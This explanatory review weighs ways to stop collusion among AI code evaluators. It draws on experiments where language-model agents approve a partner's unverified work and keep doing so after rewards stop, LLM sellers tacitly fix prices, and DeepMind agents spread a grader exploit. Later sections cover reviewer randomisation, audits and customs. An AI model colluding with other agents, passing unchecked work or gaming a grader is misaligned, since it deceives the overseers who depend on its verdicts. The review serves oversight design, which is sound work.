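Bringing in a newcomer running a different model didn't reliably prevent collusion from returning. With the reward on, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs. Two fresh agents with the same mix of models colluded within five episodes in only 38 of 90 runs.

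Joint acceptance depended on the newcomer's model. When the experienced agent was Gemini, the rate was 49% with a Gemini newcomer, 78% with DeepSeek and 27% with GPT-6-Luna. Before adding a model to its pool for variety, the company could test how quickly fresh copies learn to approve work without checking it.

### What ended the collusion

Cahyono also tried to end the collusion without replacing any agents. When the agents read that the reward had stopped, joint acceptance was still 56% with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" now that there were no rewards, but still accepted. While the reward was still in place, deducting 10 points for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes.

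Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history. Erasing only their past messages to each other ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna pairs, reduced it to 45% in Gemini pairs and left it at 100% in DeepSeek pairs. Collusion may therefore continue if an operator clears the chat but keeps an evaluator's private notes and verdict record.

Limiting memory might sometimes replace rotation. In a follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only their last five episodes after the reward stopped. Joint acceptance ended within a few episodes, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. But erasing memory is much less effective while the reward continues, because fresh agents can learn joint acceptance too, as they did when Cahyono replaced both agents.

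Changing the channel so that agents could follow the rule worked better. Cahyono told the agents they could now send complete logs, and made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, even though she still remembered colluding.

The software company could have a similar problem without noticing it. It might require evaluators to run the full test suite before approving a change but give them too little time to do so. An evaluator that rejected everything would be useless, so the company might reward evaluators that approve changes based on the worker's summary. A longer time limit would fix this problem, but changing the pairings would not.

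The agents' behaviour under the working rule also shows that they weren't committed to colluding. In another test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no", but colluding agents didn't lie in any of their 60 answers. When the partner had warned that work might be wrong, agents from colluding pairs accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases.

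An explicit agreement came before the collusion in only nine of the 45 main histories, five with Gemini and four with DeepSeek. In the others, an agent had relaxed the rule on its own. Much of what Cahyono calls collusion therefore looks more like a learned habit than a side agreement, which may be why it persisted so well after a change of partner. Rotation might work better against an evaluator that passes faulty code in return for a favour, but this game can't show this.

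### From one replacement to a pool

Cahyono studied one game and replaced agents only once per run. All the saved pairs had started colluding within ten episodes, so pairs that took longer to start might also be easier to change. Some results differed when five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code. When one agent was replaced and the reward had stopped, the remaining agent still accepted half of the unverified work. But when Cahyono told the original pairs that the reward had stopped, their collusion almost disappeared.

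The biggest difference from the software company's pool is that every newcomer started with no memory of the game. If ten evaluators keep their memories, rotation replaces one experienced evaluator with another that may have learned the same habit from a different worker.

Cahyono's figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if two such agents met. With the reward on, agents that kept their memories accepted unverified work from a newcomer of the same model in 75% of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 81% with Gemini. If two of these agents from different pairs decided independently at these rates, both would accept in about 56%, 98% and 66% of episodes, respectively. These estimates are higher than the 33%, 79% and 49% that Cahyono found with fresh newcomers. They may be too low, since the newcomers' rejections may have made the experienced agents stricter.

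No published experiment seems to have drawn AI evaluators at random for every review, let them keep their memories and measured whether they collude. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) comes closer on assignment, although its setting is scientific publishing. It models peer review over many cycles and concludes that the assignment rule determines how far collusion can reach.

Results from people may not apply to AI agents. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared fixed with shuffled opponents. People cooperated more when they kept the same opponent, as repeated-game theory suggests, but the language models as a group cooperated slightly less when they did. Several of the models cooperated almost all the time with either kind of opponent. If AI agents also keep corrupt bargains whether or not they expect to meet again, rotation will have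 less effect on them than it had on students.

Random assignment also relies on workers not knowing which evaluators would collude. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some language-model agents can recognise willing partners among strangers. The company therefore shouldn't assume that two agents need a shared history to start colluding.

### More agents and more varied agents

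A larger pool of evaluators makes repeat meetings rarer, and a more varied one makes shared blind spots less likely. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how the number and variety of agents affect collusion in a different setting, where language models set prices for competing sellers.

In each period, every seller chooses a price and then sees its own sales and profit. In most versions it also sees its rivals' past prices. The sellers can't send messages, but they can keep prices high by matching each other's prices. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. They stopped a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 consecutive periods. In the main condition, the prompt told both sellers to care about future profits, and the sellers settled on an average price of $1.80. The competitive price,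 at which no seller could gain if it alone changed its price, was $1.47.

With three sellers the average price rose to $2.00. With four it fell to $1.63, and the sellers took 542 periods to settle instead of 195. Five sellers never settled. Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding agents breaks up collusion, but they compare every price with $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. In their model, the competitive price is

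1 + 0.25/(1 − s),

where 1 is the cost of the product and s is each seller's share of demand. More sellers means a smaller s and therefore a lower competitive price. The last two columns of the table correct for this.

| Sellers | Average price | Excess over $1.47 | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Excess over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
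| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

The figure for five sellers is the average of the lowest prices in the final period, because their prices never converged. In the corrected comparison, four sellers raised prices about as far above the competitive level as two did, and five kept prices somewhat above that level. Adding sellers made collusion slower and less stable, but the evidence that it ended collusion is weaker.

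The effect of variety depended on how the sellers differed. Prices were 10% above the competitive level, instead of 22%, when one seller was prompted to consider only current profit, and 7% above it when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. When a language model was paired with Q-learning, an older method that learns the most profitable prices by trial and error, prices were 2% or 8% above the competitive level, depending on whether the Q-learning agent had stopped learning. But two related language models, one with more than twice as many parameters as the other, kept prices 21% above the competitive level. The larger model tended to set a price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

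The company's evaluators will probably all be language models, so the Q-learning result doesn't help it much. A smaller version of the same model may add little protection. The result for past prices is more useful because a worker and an evaluator who collude also need to see whether each has kept its side of the bargain. This result supports hiding evaluators' names and past verdicts, although Keppo and colleagues didn't test that in a reviewing task.

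A single seller that cuts its price can take customers from all the others, but a single honest evaluator can block a faulty change only if the company draws that evaluator. Adding sellers is therefore more like enlarging a panel in which any member can block a change than enlarging a pool from which the company draws one evaluator. Because the sellers stayed together throughout each run, the experiments show how many agents can collude at once but not what happens when partners keep changing.

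### Honest agents among dishonest ones

The theory of repeated meetings suggests that a few honest evaluators scattered through a large pool can undermine collusion. A Google DeepMind experiment gives some idea of how honest agents behave when others cheat. The company published it on 3 September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, according to The Indian Express.

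In the experiment described in *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), a hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to solve 71 mathematical problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read accepted proofs in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating. The first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed the problem permanently, so no other agent could earn credit for it.

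The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a flaw in the automated grader. The exploit spread through the library and private messages, and agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems in about 27 minutes. Kumari reports that 9% of the agents cheated readily and another 5% cheated after first following the rules. 24% exposed the cheating by warning others or filing complaints, and 62% never noticed it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

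The proportions can illustrate what a random draw might achieve, although these agents were not colluding with an evaluator, since the grader was a program. If the software company drew one evaluator from a population like this, it would have a 24% chance of getting one that exposed cheating. A panel of three would contain at least one such evaluator about 56% of the time. The real figures could be higher, because an evaluator's job is to inspect work, while many of DeepMind's agents were busy with their own proofs. They could be lower if the worker hid its faults better.

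The agents that objected couldn't remove a fraudulent proof or reopen a problem, and their complaints went to a channel that nobody read during the run. An evaluator in code review can reject the change it was given, but if it discovers a cheating method that other workers are using, rejecting one change won't stop them. The company also needs someone to read the evaluator's reports and act on them.

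The lack of enforcement may have led more agents to cheat. The Next Web reports that one agent concluded the warning in its instructions was a bluff after seeing others go unpunished. By contrast, when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, two sellers that cared about future profits lowered their average price from $2.31 to $1.04, close to the product's cost. An instruction may be enough when agents have little reason to ignore it, but DeepMind's agents could see that rule-breakers were winning problems.

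DeepMind's researchers argue against simply cutting off communication between agents. The library that spread the cheating also allowed other agents to discover it, and the researchers expect agents without an official channel to build a hidden one. But all the agents in the published accounts had official channels, so the experiment doesn't show how a more isolated group would have behaved. The company could also restrict only some channels, for example by preventing workers and evaluators from reading each other's notes while giving each evaluator a private line to a human who reads its reports.

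## Randomised reviewer assignment at scientific conferences

Computer science conferences resemble the software company more closely than the bribery experiments do. They receive thousands of papers at once, recruit many of the authors as reviewers, and use software to decide who reviews what. Reviewers can therefore trade favours, as two coding agents could if each reviewed the other's changes. Xing and Brian (2026) report in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS received more than 21,000 papers in its latest cycle, up from about 2,400 a decade ago.

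Before the assignment, reviewers bid on papers by marking the ones they would like to review. The software combines these bids with a measure of how closely each paper matches a reviewer's publications. Bidding takes almost no effort, and nobody checks whether the interest is genuine. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes an account of one computing community in which investigators found committee members and authors bidding on each other's papers and pushing for their acceptance.

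The software company doesn't need to let its evaluators bid. But an evaluator could still influence the assignment if it can affect the information the company uses to match evaluators to code, such as a record of which ones review payment code well.

### Capping each reviewer's chance

Jecmen and colleagues limit the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Their method has three steps:

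1. The conference calculates a similarity score S for each reviewer and paper, which predicts how well that reviewer would review that paper.
2. A linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds the probability F of assigning each reviewer to each paper. It maximises the sum of S × F over all pairs. Each paper must get the required number of reviewers, no reviewer may get too many papers, and no F may exceed the cap.
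3. The software draws an actual assignment that matches these probabilities.

Suppose a conference has three papers and three reviewers, and each reviewer takes one paper. Reviewer C has secretly promised paper 1's author a good review. A positive bid doubles a reviewer's similarity score with a paper and a negative bid halves it, so C bids for paper 1 and against the other two.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
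|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reviewer B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer C without bids | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Reviewer C with dishonest bids | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Without C's bids, the best assignment gives paper 1 to A, paper 2 to B and paper 3 to C, for a total score of 2.0. With them, the best assignment gives paper 1 to C, paper 2 to B and paper 3 to A, for a total of 2.1, so C is certain to get the paper it wants.

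With a cap of 50%, the software in effect tosses a coin between two assignments. On heads, C gets paper 1 as before. On tails, A gets paper 1, B gets paper 3 and C gets paper 2. C can't raise the 50% chance of getting paper 1 by bidding more aggressively.

The cap also lowers the average score when everyone is honest, because the software can use the best assignment only half the time. The other half of the time, it gives paper 1 to B, paper 2 to C and paper 3 to A, which scores 1.7. The average is 1.85, which is 7.5% below the best assignment's score of 2.0.

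The software has to decide the reviewer-paper pairs together. In the honest case, A and B each have a 50% chance of getting paper 1, so deciding each pair separately would leave the paper without a reviewer a quarter of the time. The software looks for a loop of undecided pairs, in which raising A's chance of paper 1 lowers B's, which raises B's chance of paper 2, and so on back to A. It shifts probability around the loop in a random direction until at least one pair's probability reaches 0 or 1, then looks for another loop. It weights the choice of direction so that each pair keeps its intended probability overall. In this example, a single loop settles all three papers.

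Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a dishonest bidder using data from ICLR 2018, another machine-learning conference. The reviewer whose publications were the eighth-closest match to a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it by bidding for it and against everything else. The hundredth-closest reviewer got the paper this way more than a quarter of the time. A 50% cap on assignment probability kept every reviewer's chance at or below one half.

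### What the cap costs

The ICLR data covered 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With a 50% cap, the assignment kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. When Jecmen and colleagues instead maximised the expected similarity of the worst-served paper, the assignment kept 92.7% under the same cap.

Xing and Brian summarise the loss found in this paper as 5–15%. The 9.2% loss falls within that range, but the range doesn't appear in the paper's main results. The loss also depends on the cap and on how many suitable reviewers each submission has. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a stricter cap of 35% reduced the average similarity of honest reviewers' assignments by only 3.2%.

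Similarity is only a prediction of how good a review will be. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) examined actual reviews from two events that used the method: a 2021 workshop on differential privacy with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and AAAI 2022, a general AI conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers.

The random draw let Saveski and colleagues estimate what would have happened without a cap. They gave more weight to reviews from reviewer-paper pairs that the uncapped software would have chosen. If a pair had a 50% chance of assignment under the cap but would have been certain without it, its review counted twice. They found that randomisation reduced review quality only very slightly. However, they measured quality by reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, and they needed further assumptions about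 pairs that had no chance of assignment under the cap.

OpenReview, a widely used conference management system, has offered the method since 2021, and AAAI used it again in 2023. The organisers of these events don't seem to have reported whether collusion fell. Jecmen and colleagues point out that organisers can't measure this at a real conference, because they don't know which reviewers were manipulating their assignments.

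Conferences have set the same maximum probability for every reviewer-paper pair, which can make the assignment less random than it could be. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two research fields, one with three papers and three reviewers and the other with two of each. The cap has to be at least 50%, or some papers in the smaller field would go to reviewers from outside it. In the larger field, each reviewer could have a one-in-three chance of each paper without lowering similarity. But the linear programme scores this no higher than giving each paper to one of only two reviewers, and standard software tends to choose the less random solution. Xu and colleagues change the objective so that each further increase in a pair's probability counts for less, which rewards spreading the chances more widely.

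### Groups of colluding reviewers

Capping the probability of each reviewer-paper pair doesn't stop a large group of colluders. If a paper needs three reviewers and the cap is 50%, the six reviewers with the highest scores for that paper could fill all three places every time if they were all colluding, because their probabilities add up to three. Even two colluders could outvote an honest third reviewer.

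Ideally, a conference could set a separate limit for each pair of reviewers on the chance that both are assigned to the same paper. Jecmen and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

In a simpler, practical version, the conference divides reviewers into groups, for example by university, and allows at most one member of each group on a paper. This adds one rule to the linear programme: for each paper, the probabilities of a group's members must add up to no more than one. When Jecmen and colleagues divided the ICLR reviewers into random groups of 15, the rule did not reduce similarity below its level with the cap alone. With only three groups of 811, the assignment kept 99.1% of that similarity.

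The software company could use the same rule to prevent two evaluators that run on the same model from serving on one panel. But the rule works only for groups the organiser knows about, so it would not separate reviewers from different universities who agree online to collude.

### Detecting rings from their bids

If a conference could identify colluders from their bids, it could block them without changing everyone else's assignments. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues tested whether this was possible in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) by adding artificial collusion rings to two datasets. The first contained real bids from AAMAS 2021, an AI conference, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers. The second contained synthetic bids by 2,483 reviewers on 2,446 real papers. They varied the size of the ring and how heavily its members bid on each other's papers,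 then ran several algorithms for detecting fraud or unusually dense networks.

When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group flagged by the best algorithm overlapped with the true ring by 31% on average. The overlap is the number of colluders flagged, divided by the number of people who were either flagged or in the ring. An algorithm that flagged ten people, five of them innocent, would score 33%.

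Some algorithms found large rings whose members bid heavily on each other's papers. Smaller or less active rings were harder to distinguish from honest reviewers in the same research field, who also tend to bid on each other's work. Colluders who escaped detection got an accomplice assigned to up to 30% of their papers in the first dataset and up to 24% in the second. Up to 54% of these colluders in the first dataset and up to 35% in the second had an accomplice assigned to at least one paper.

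These algorithms used only bids and authorship, so additional data might improve them. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) proposes a newer method but also tests it on artificial manipulation, because no dataset identifies real colluders. The method assumes that colluders share an academic background, and the paper acknowledges that invented research profiles may escape the first stage of detection.

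A false accusation can ruin a researcher's career, so conferences need strong evidence before they act. The software company could replace an AI evaluator it suspects of collusion on weaker evidence.

### Collusion between strangers

Xing and Brian study reviewers who recruit strangers on public platforms, offering to exchange bids and high scores at a named conference. Their model has four stages:

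1. A reviewer posts an offer and a stranger replies.
2. One of them reveals which paper is theirs, at the risk that the other reports them. The other then decides whether to do the same.
3. Each privately decides whether to bid on the other's paper.
4. A reviewer who gets the partner's paper writes either an honest review or an inflated one.

Collusion fails if the two colluders deal with each other only once. Writing an inflated review takes extra effort and risks punishment without helping the colluder's own paper, so a colluder always does better by reviewing honestly, however valuable an acceptance would be. By backward induction, neither bids and nobody posts an offer.

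Xing and Brian explain why such offers exist anyway. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every few months, and members of the recruitment group can name anyone who broke a deal. As with the repeated favours between a worker and an evaluator, collusion lasts only if future benefits matter enough:

δ ≥ (DP + E + K/a) / B.

Here δ is the discount factor from one conference to the next, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. D is the chance that the conference detects an inflated review, P is the penalty, and E is the extra effort of writing the review. K is the loss from using up a bid, a is the chance that a bid leads to the assignment, and B is the value of receiving an inflated review.

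Xing and Brian calculate that, with δ at 0.85 and a penalty five times the benefit, collusion becomes unsustainable once the conference detects more than 11.3% of inflated reviews. In a simulated population of 20,000 reviewers, the threshold was 7.9%. Patient partners can still collude if detection improves but stays below the threshold. The four types of detector that Xing and Brian tested seem far from reaching it. The best score was 0.322 on a scale where 1 means finding every colluder and accusing nobody else.

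### Why randomisation may do more than detection

Xing and Brian's model gives a threshold for detection, but they would prioritise lowering *a*, the chance that a dishonest bid succeeds. In their simulation of a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, colluders using the strongest strategy got the assignment they wanted 67.3% of the time without a cap and 31.1% with a cap of 35%. Forbidding two reviewers from reviewing each other's papers, as AAAI did in 2021, reduced their success only to 66.5%. A ring of three can avoid that rule by having each member review the next member's paper.

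The lower success rate would not end collusion by itself. The simulation's figures imply that the δ needed to sustain it rises only from about 0.38 to 0.41, still far below 0.85. The larger effect is that colluders would find it harder to monitor each other. Bids are private, so a colluder whose partner isn't assigned the paper can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid.

Without the cap, a faithful partner would miss the assignment at three conferences in a row only about 3.5% of the time, so the colluders could end a partnership after three misses and rarely punish a faithful partner. With the cap, a faithful partner would miss three in a row about 33% of the time. To keep the risk of punishing a faithful partner below 10%, the colluders would have to wait for seven misses. But the threat of ending the partnership deters a partner from skipping bids only if it takes effect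 within five misses, so no rule can satisfy both requirements.

The detection threshold therefore doesn't weaken the case for randomisation. The cap reduces what colluders gain and makes their deal harder to enforce, while existing detectors probably miss too much collusion to deter them. Xing and Brian recommend publishing the cap, because colluders who don't know how often an honest bid fails will doubt their partners less.

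This second effect matters less for colleagues who already trust each other, since they have less need to monitor bids. Strangers might get around it by exchanging screenshots of their bids, though a partner could fake one or change the bid afterwards. The result comes from a simulation for which Xing and Brian had to assume several important values, including the penalty and the benefit of an inflated review.

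The software company could create similar uncertainty by hiding evaluators' names. But AI evaluators may find collusion easier to sustain than people do, because writing a convincing favourable review takes them little effort. When Xing and Brian reduced this effort from 40% to 8% of the benefit, the share of simulated reviewers who could sustain collusion rose from 68.2% to 91.9%.

Collusion may not show up in overall quality figures either. When 5% of reviewers colluded in the simulated conference, the strongest strategy displaced 70 honest papers out of about 1,500 acceptances. Average quality hardly changed because the replacements were also close to the acceptance threshold. *CABAL* (2026) traces such effects by comparing simulated conferences that differ only in how their artificial reviewers behave. It measures separately whether colluders get the papers they want and whether this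 changes their reviews.

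## Field evidence from randomised inspections and assigned inspectors

Conference organisers can't measure how much collusion their random draws prevent. Some researchers who study inspections have avoided this problem by repeating the inspectors' measurements. Their studies cover three separate changes: a higher chance of inspection, surprise inspections, and inspectors the inspected party couldn't choose.

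### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

The closest field test of randomly assigned evaluators took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year to measure pollution. A plant that disliked its report could hire another auditor, so auditors gained from a reputation for leniency. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

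Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, regardless of its findings.
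- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20% chance, but the engineers came unannounced.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements that auditors didn't expect at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with almost three quarters between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

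The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on more honest auditors joining the scheme. For the software company, this suggests an evaluator that passes bad code under one set of rules may check properly under another.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

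### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment doesn't show the effect of random assignment alone, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together. The sample was too small to test each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat measurements would give auditors little reason to be accurate if plants could still reward leniency by rehiring them. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. A generous fee without repeat measurements would leave auditors free to take side payments.

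Pay for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Something else might have changed at the same time, but the jump suggests that some false reporting had persisted despite random assignment and repeat measurements, and that the new pay reduced it.

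The old system already had a form of rotation, which limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, but it was still corrupt. Duflo and colleagues list the limit among the safeguards that existed on paper, so the regulator may not have enforced it strictly. Even under strict enforcement, though, the plant would have chosen its next auditor. A lenient auditor that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win work at another. The software company would have the same problem if it made workers change evaluators regularly but let them pick the replacements.

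The experiment also didn't test whether hiding the auditor's identity helps. Plants under both sets of rules arranged audit dates in advance, so they knew who was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. Only the engineers' visits were a surprise. The company could similarly have a trusted reviewer re-check a random fifth of all verdicts, and score evaluators on how closely their verdicts match the reviewer's.

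### When insiders rig the draw

Customs records from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, give clearer evidence about the random assignment itself. Importers there use brokers, who file a declaration for each shipment. An inspector then checks the declaration and the tax due. The official rules required the port's software to assign inspectors at random, except that faster inspectors would receive more declarations. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule to check whether assignments were rigged.

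Under random assignment, an inspector who handles 6% of all declarations in half a year should also handle about 6% of any one broker's declarations, or roughly 10 out of 173, the average number per broker. The probability of her handling more than 18 would be below 1%, so a count of 40 would suggest that somebody had steered declarations to her. Using a stricter version of this test, Chalendard and colleagues found that 10% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017 came from inspector-broker pairs that were matched suspiciously often. Inspectors cleared these declarations faster, reported fraud less often and added less to the tax bill. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port would have collected 3% more tax without the scheme.

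The researchers didn't observe any bribes, but they believe that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to assign them particular inspectors. If so, the random draw was an obstacle, because a broker who could bribe any inspector would not have needed to rig it. Willing inspectors also seem to have been scarce. In a typical half-year, two of the port's roughly 16 inspectors accounted for 55% of the lost revenue. If the draw had been random, a broker would have had about a one-in-eight chance of getting one of those two.

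In November 2017 the customs service handed the draw to GasyNet, an outside contractor. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared and tax revenue per declaration rose, but the pairings returned about four months later and the increase in revenue did not last. IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of a new declaration, which kept that declaration out of the draw. They withheld about 7% of declarations over the following year, and many of these went to inspectors who had previously worked suspiciously often with the same brokers.

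Among the declarations that did go through GasyNet's draw, some brokers and inspectors still met unusually often by chance, but those inspectors were no more lenient than others. This suggests that a few extra chance meetings weren't enough to start an exchange of favours. It doesn't rule out collusion under properly random assignment, since an inspector might have favoured a broker no matter how often they met.

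Chalendard and colleagues warn against treating the handover as a controlled experiment, because the customs service had also disciplined inspectors and suspended the head of its IT department. Those measures may explain part of the initial rise in revenue. The return of the suspicious pairings is easier to interpret because it occurred only among the withheld declarations.

GasyNet could identify the withheld declarations by comparing its own daily list with the list of goods that had cleared customs. The software company could similarly compare its log of random draws with its list of merged changes to find any change that had bypassed the draw. It should also be careful with performance figures, because an evaluator that can influence which code it receives could look like a top performer. In Toamasina, the most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues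 because the scheme sent them the most valuable shipments.

### China's double random inspections

Customs officials also gave China the idea for its national system of random inspections. China Daily reports that the premier learned of the method while visiting customs officials in Tianjin in 2014. The government promoted random inspection as a way to reduce rent-seeking, in which officials use their powers for private gain. The State Council's *China to promote random inspections* (2015) summarises a circular that told government departments and local authorities to choose both inspectors and the targets of inspections at random.

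Choosing inspectors at random was new for some agencies. FDAnews' *CFDA Seeks to Safeguard Integrity of Inspections Using Double Random Approach* (2016) reports that China's drug regulator had randomised only the companies and planned to randomise the inspectors too, partly to limit corruption. Rules issued by the business registry, the State Administration for Industry and Commerce (2015), required local offices to check at least 3% of firms but only encouraged them to choose inspectors at random.

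Rules from China's Ministry of Commerce (2018) define the full method as drawing both firms and inspectors at random and promptly publishing the results. The ministry keeps a list of the matters it may inspect and registers of firms and inspectors. Inspectors must be qualified and know the business they inspect. Under a National Bureau of Statistics plan for national inspections, the bureau draws inspectors from a national pool but excludes anyone from the province under inspection. Outsiders are less likely to have ties to local firms, though they may know less about them.

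The policy spread quickly, at least in official documents. The National Development and Reform Commission (2016) wanted more than 70% of price inspections to be double random in 2016 and all of them from 2017, except those that had to cover every firm. It still required officials to investigate every complaint. The State Council (2019) then made double random checks the default for market regulation outside certain high-risk fields, replacing routine patrols and discretionary inspections. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government (2024) was still extending joint checks by several departments.

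Assigning inspectors at random can't make up for rare inspections. Zhou's *The real effect of CSRC's random inspections on corporate financial fraud* describes the rules of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), whose provincial branches must inspect at least 5% of local listed firms each year and assign the inspectors at random. By the earlier condition for deterrence, a 5% chance of detection prevents fraud only if the penalty is more than 19 times the gain. If one inspector in five took bribes, the chance of an honest inspection would fall to 4%, and the penalty would have to exceed 24 times the gain. But a firm that could always arrange for a friendly inspector would face no risk. Random assignment of inspectors therefore preserves most of the deterrence created by random selection of firms.

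Studies of the Chinese system find benefits but don't isolate the effect of this second draw. *Regulatory enforcement and corporate ESG performance* examines random environmental inspections of listed companies between 2009 and 2022 and finds that inspected companies improved their environmental, social and governance scores. *CSRC's random inspection and capital market information efficiency* finds that the share prices of inspected companies moved less closely with the market, which researchers often take as a sign that investors have more information about the company itself.

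Both studies estimate the effect of being inspected, and neither measures bribery directly. A better test would follow an agency that already chose firms at random and then began assigning inspectors at random too. If inspectors then found more violations at the same inspection rate, their random assignment would be a likely explanation.

### Raising the chance of an audit

Better-known field studies varied the risk of an audit but not how the authorities chose the auditor. In Brazil, the federal government has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action afterwards 20% more likely. The authors attribute most of the reduction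 to officials' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

That comparison measures the effect of having been audited, whereas Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, studied the effect of expecting an audit. In their experiment, the Brazilian authorities temporarily raised the yearly audit risk by about 20 percentage points in a random group of municipalities. The share of local purchasing processes with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points, but the quality of health services didn't measurably improve. The municipalities knew their risk had risen but not whether they would be audited.

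*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely check their project, whereas the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers estimated what each finished road should have cost and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The promise of an audit reduced the share of spending that was missing by 8 percentage points. Officials in these villages also hired more of their relatives, a form of favouritism that auditors find harder to detect.

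An audit announced in advance can therefore deter cheating if the evidence remains afterwards. A builder who left gravel out of a road cannot put it back on the day the auditor arrives without paying for it. A code change similarly leaves evidence once the worker has committed it.

However, the effect of extra inspections may fade once they end. Karplus and Wu studied month-long inspection campaigns against industrial pollution in China. Sulphur dioxide levels fell by 25–27% during the campaigns and returned to their previous levels within two to three months of their end. The software company might see the same pattern if it reviewed code more strictly for only a month after an incident.

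### Inspections that vendors could foresee

Surprise matters more when people can move their violations to another time or place. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested this in Chile, where the government bans the sale of Pacific hake every September while the fish reproduce. Their paper, *Slippery Fish*, is a later version of the study of fish vendors mentioned earlier. The vendors work in groups that move between neighbourhood markets on set days of the week. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

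The experiment covered 106 groups of vendors, and inspectors visited 83 of them. In 39 groups, inspectors followed a regular schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers varied the day from week to week while keeping the number of visits the same. They also varied how often inspectors came. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy hake, including fish that wasn't on display.

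| Type of inspection | Change in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with untreated groups |
|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6 percentage points |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19 percentage points |
| Twice a week | −7 percentage points |
| Once a week | −16 percentage points |

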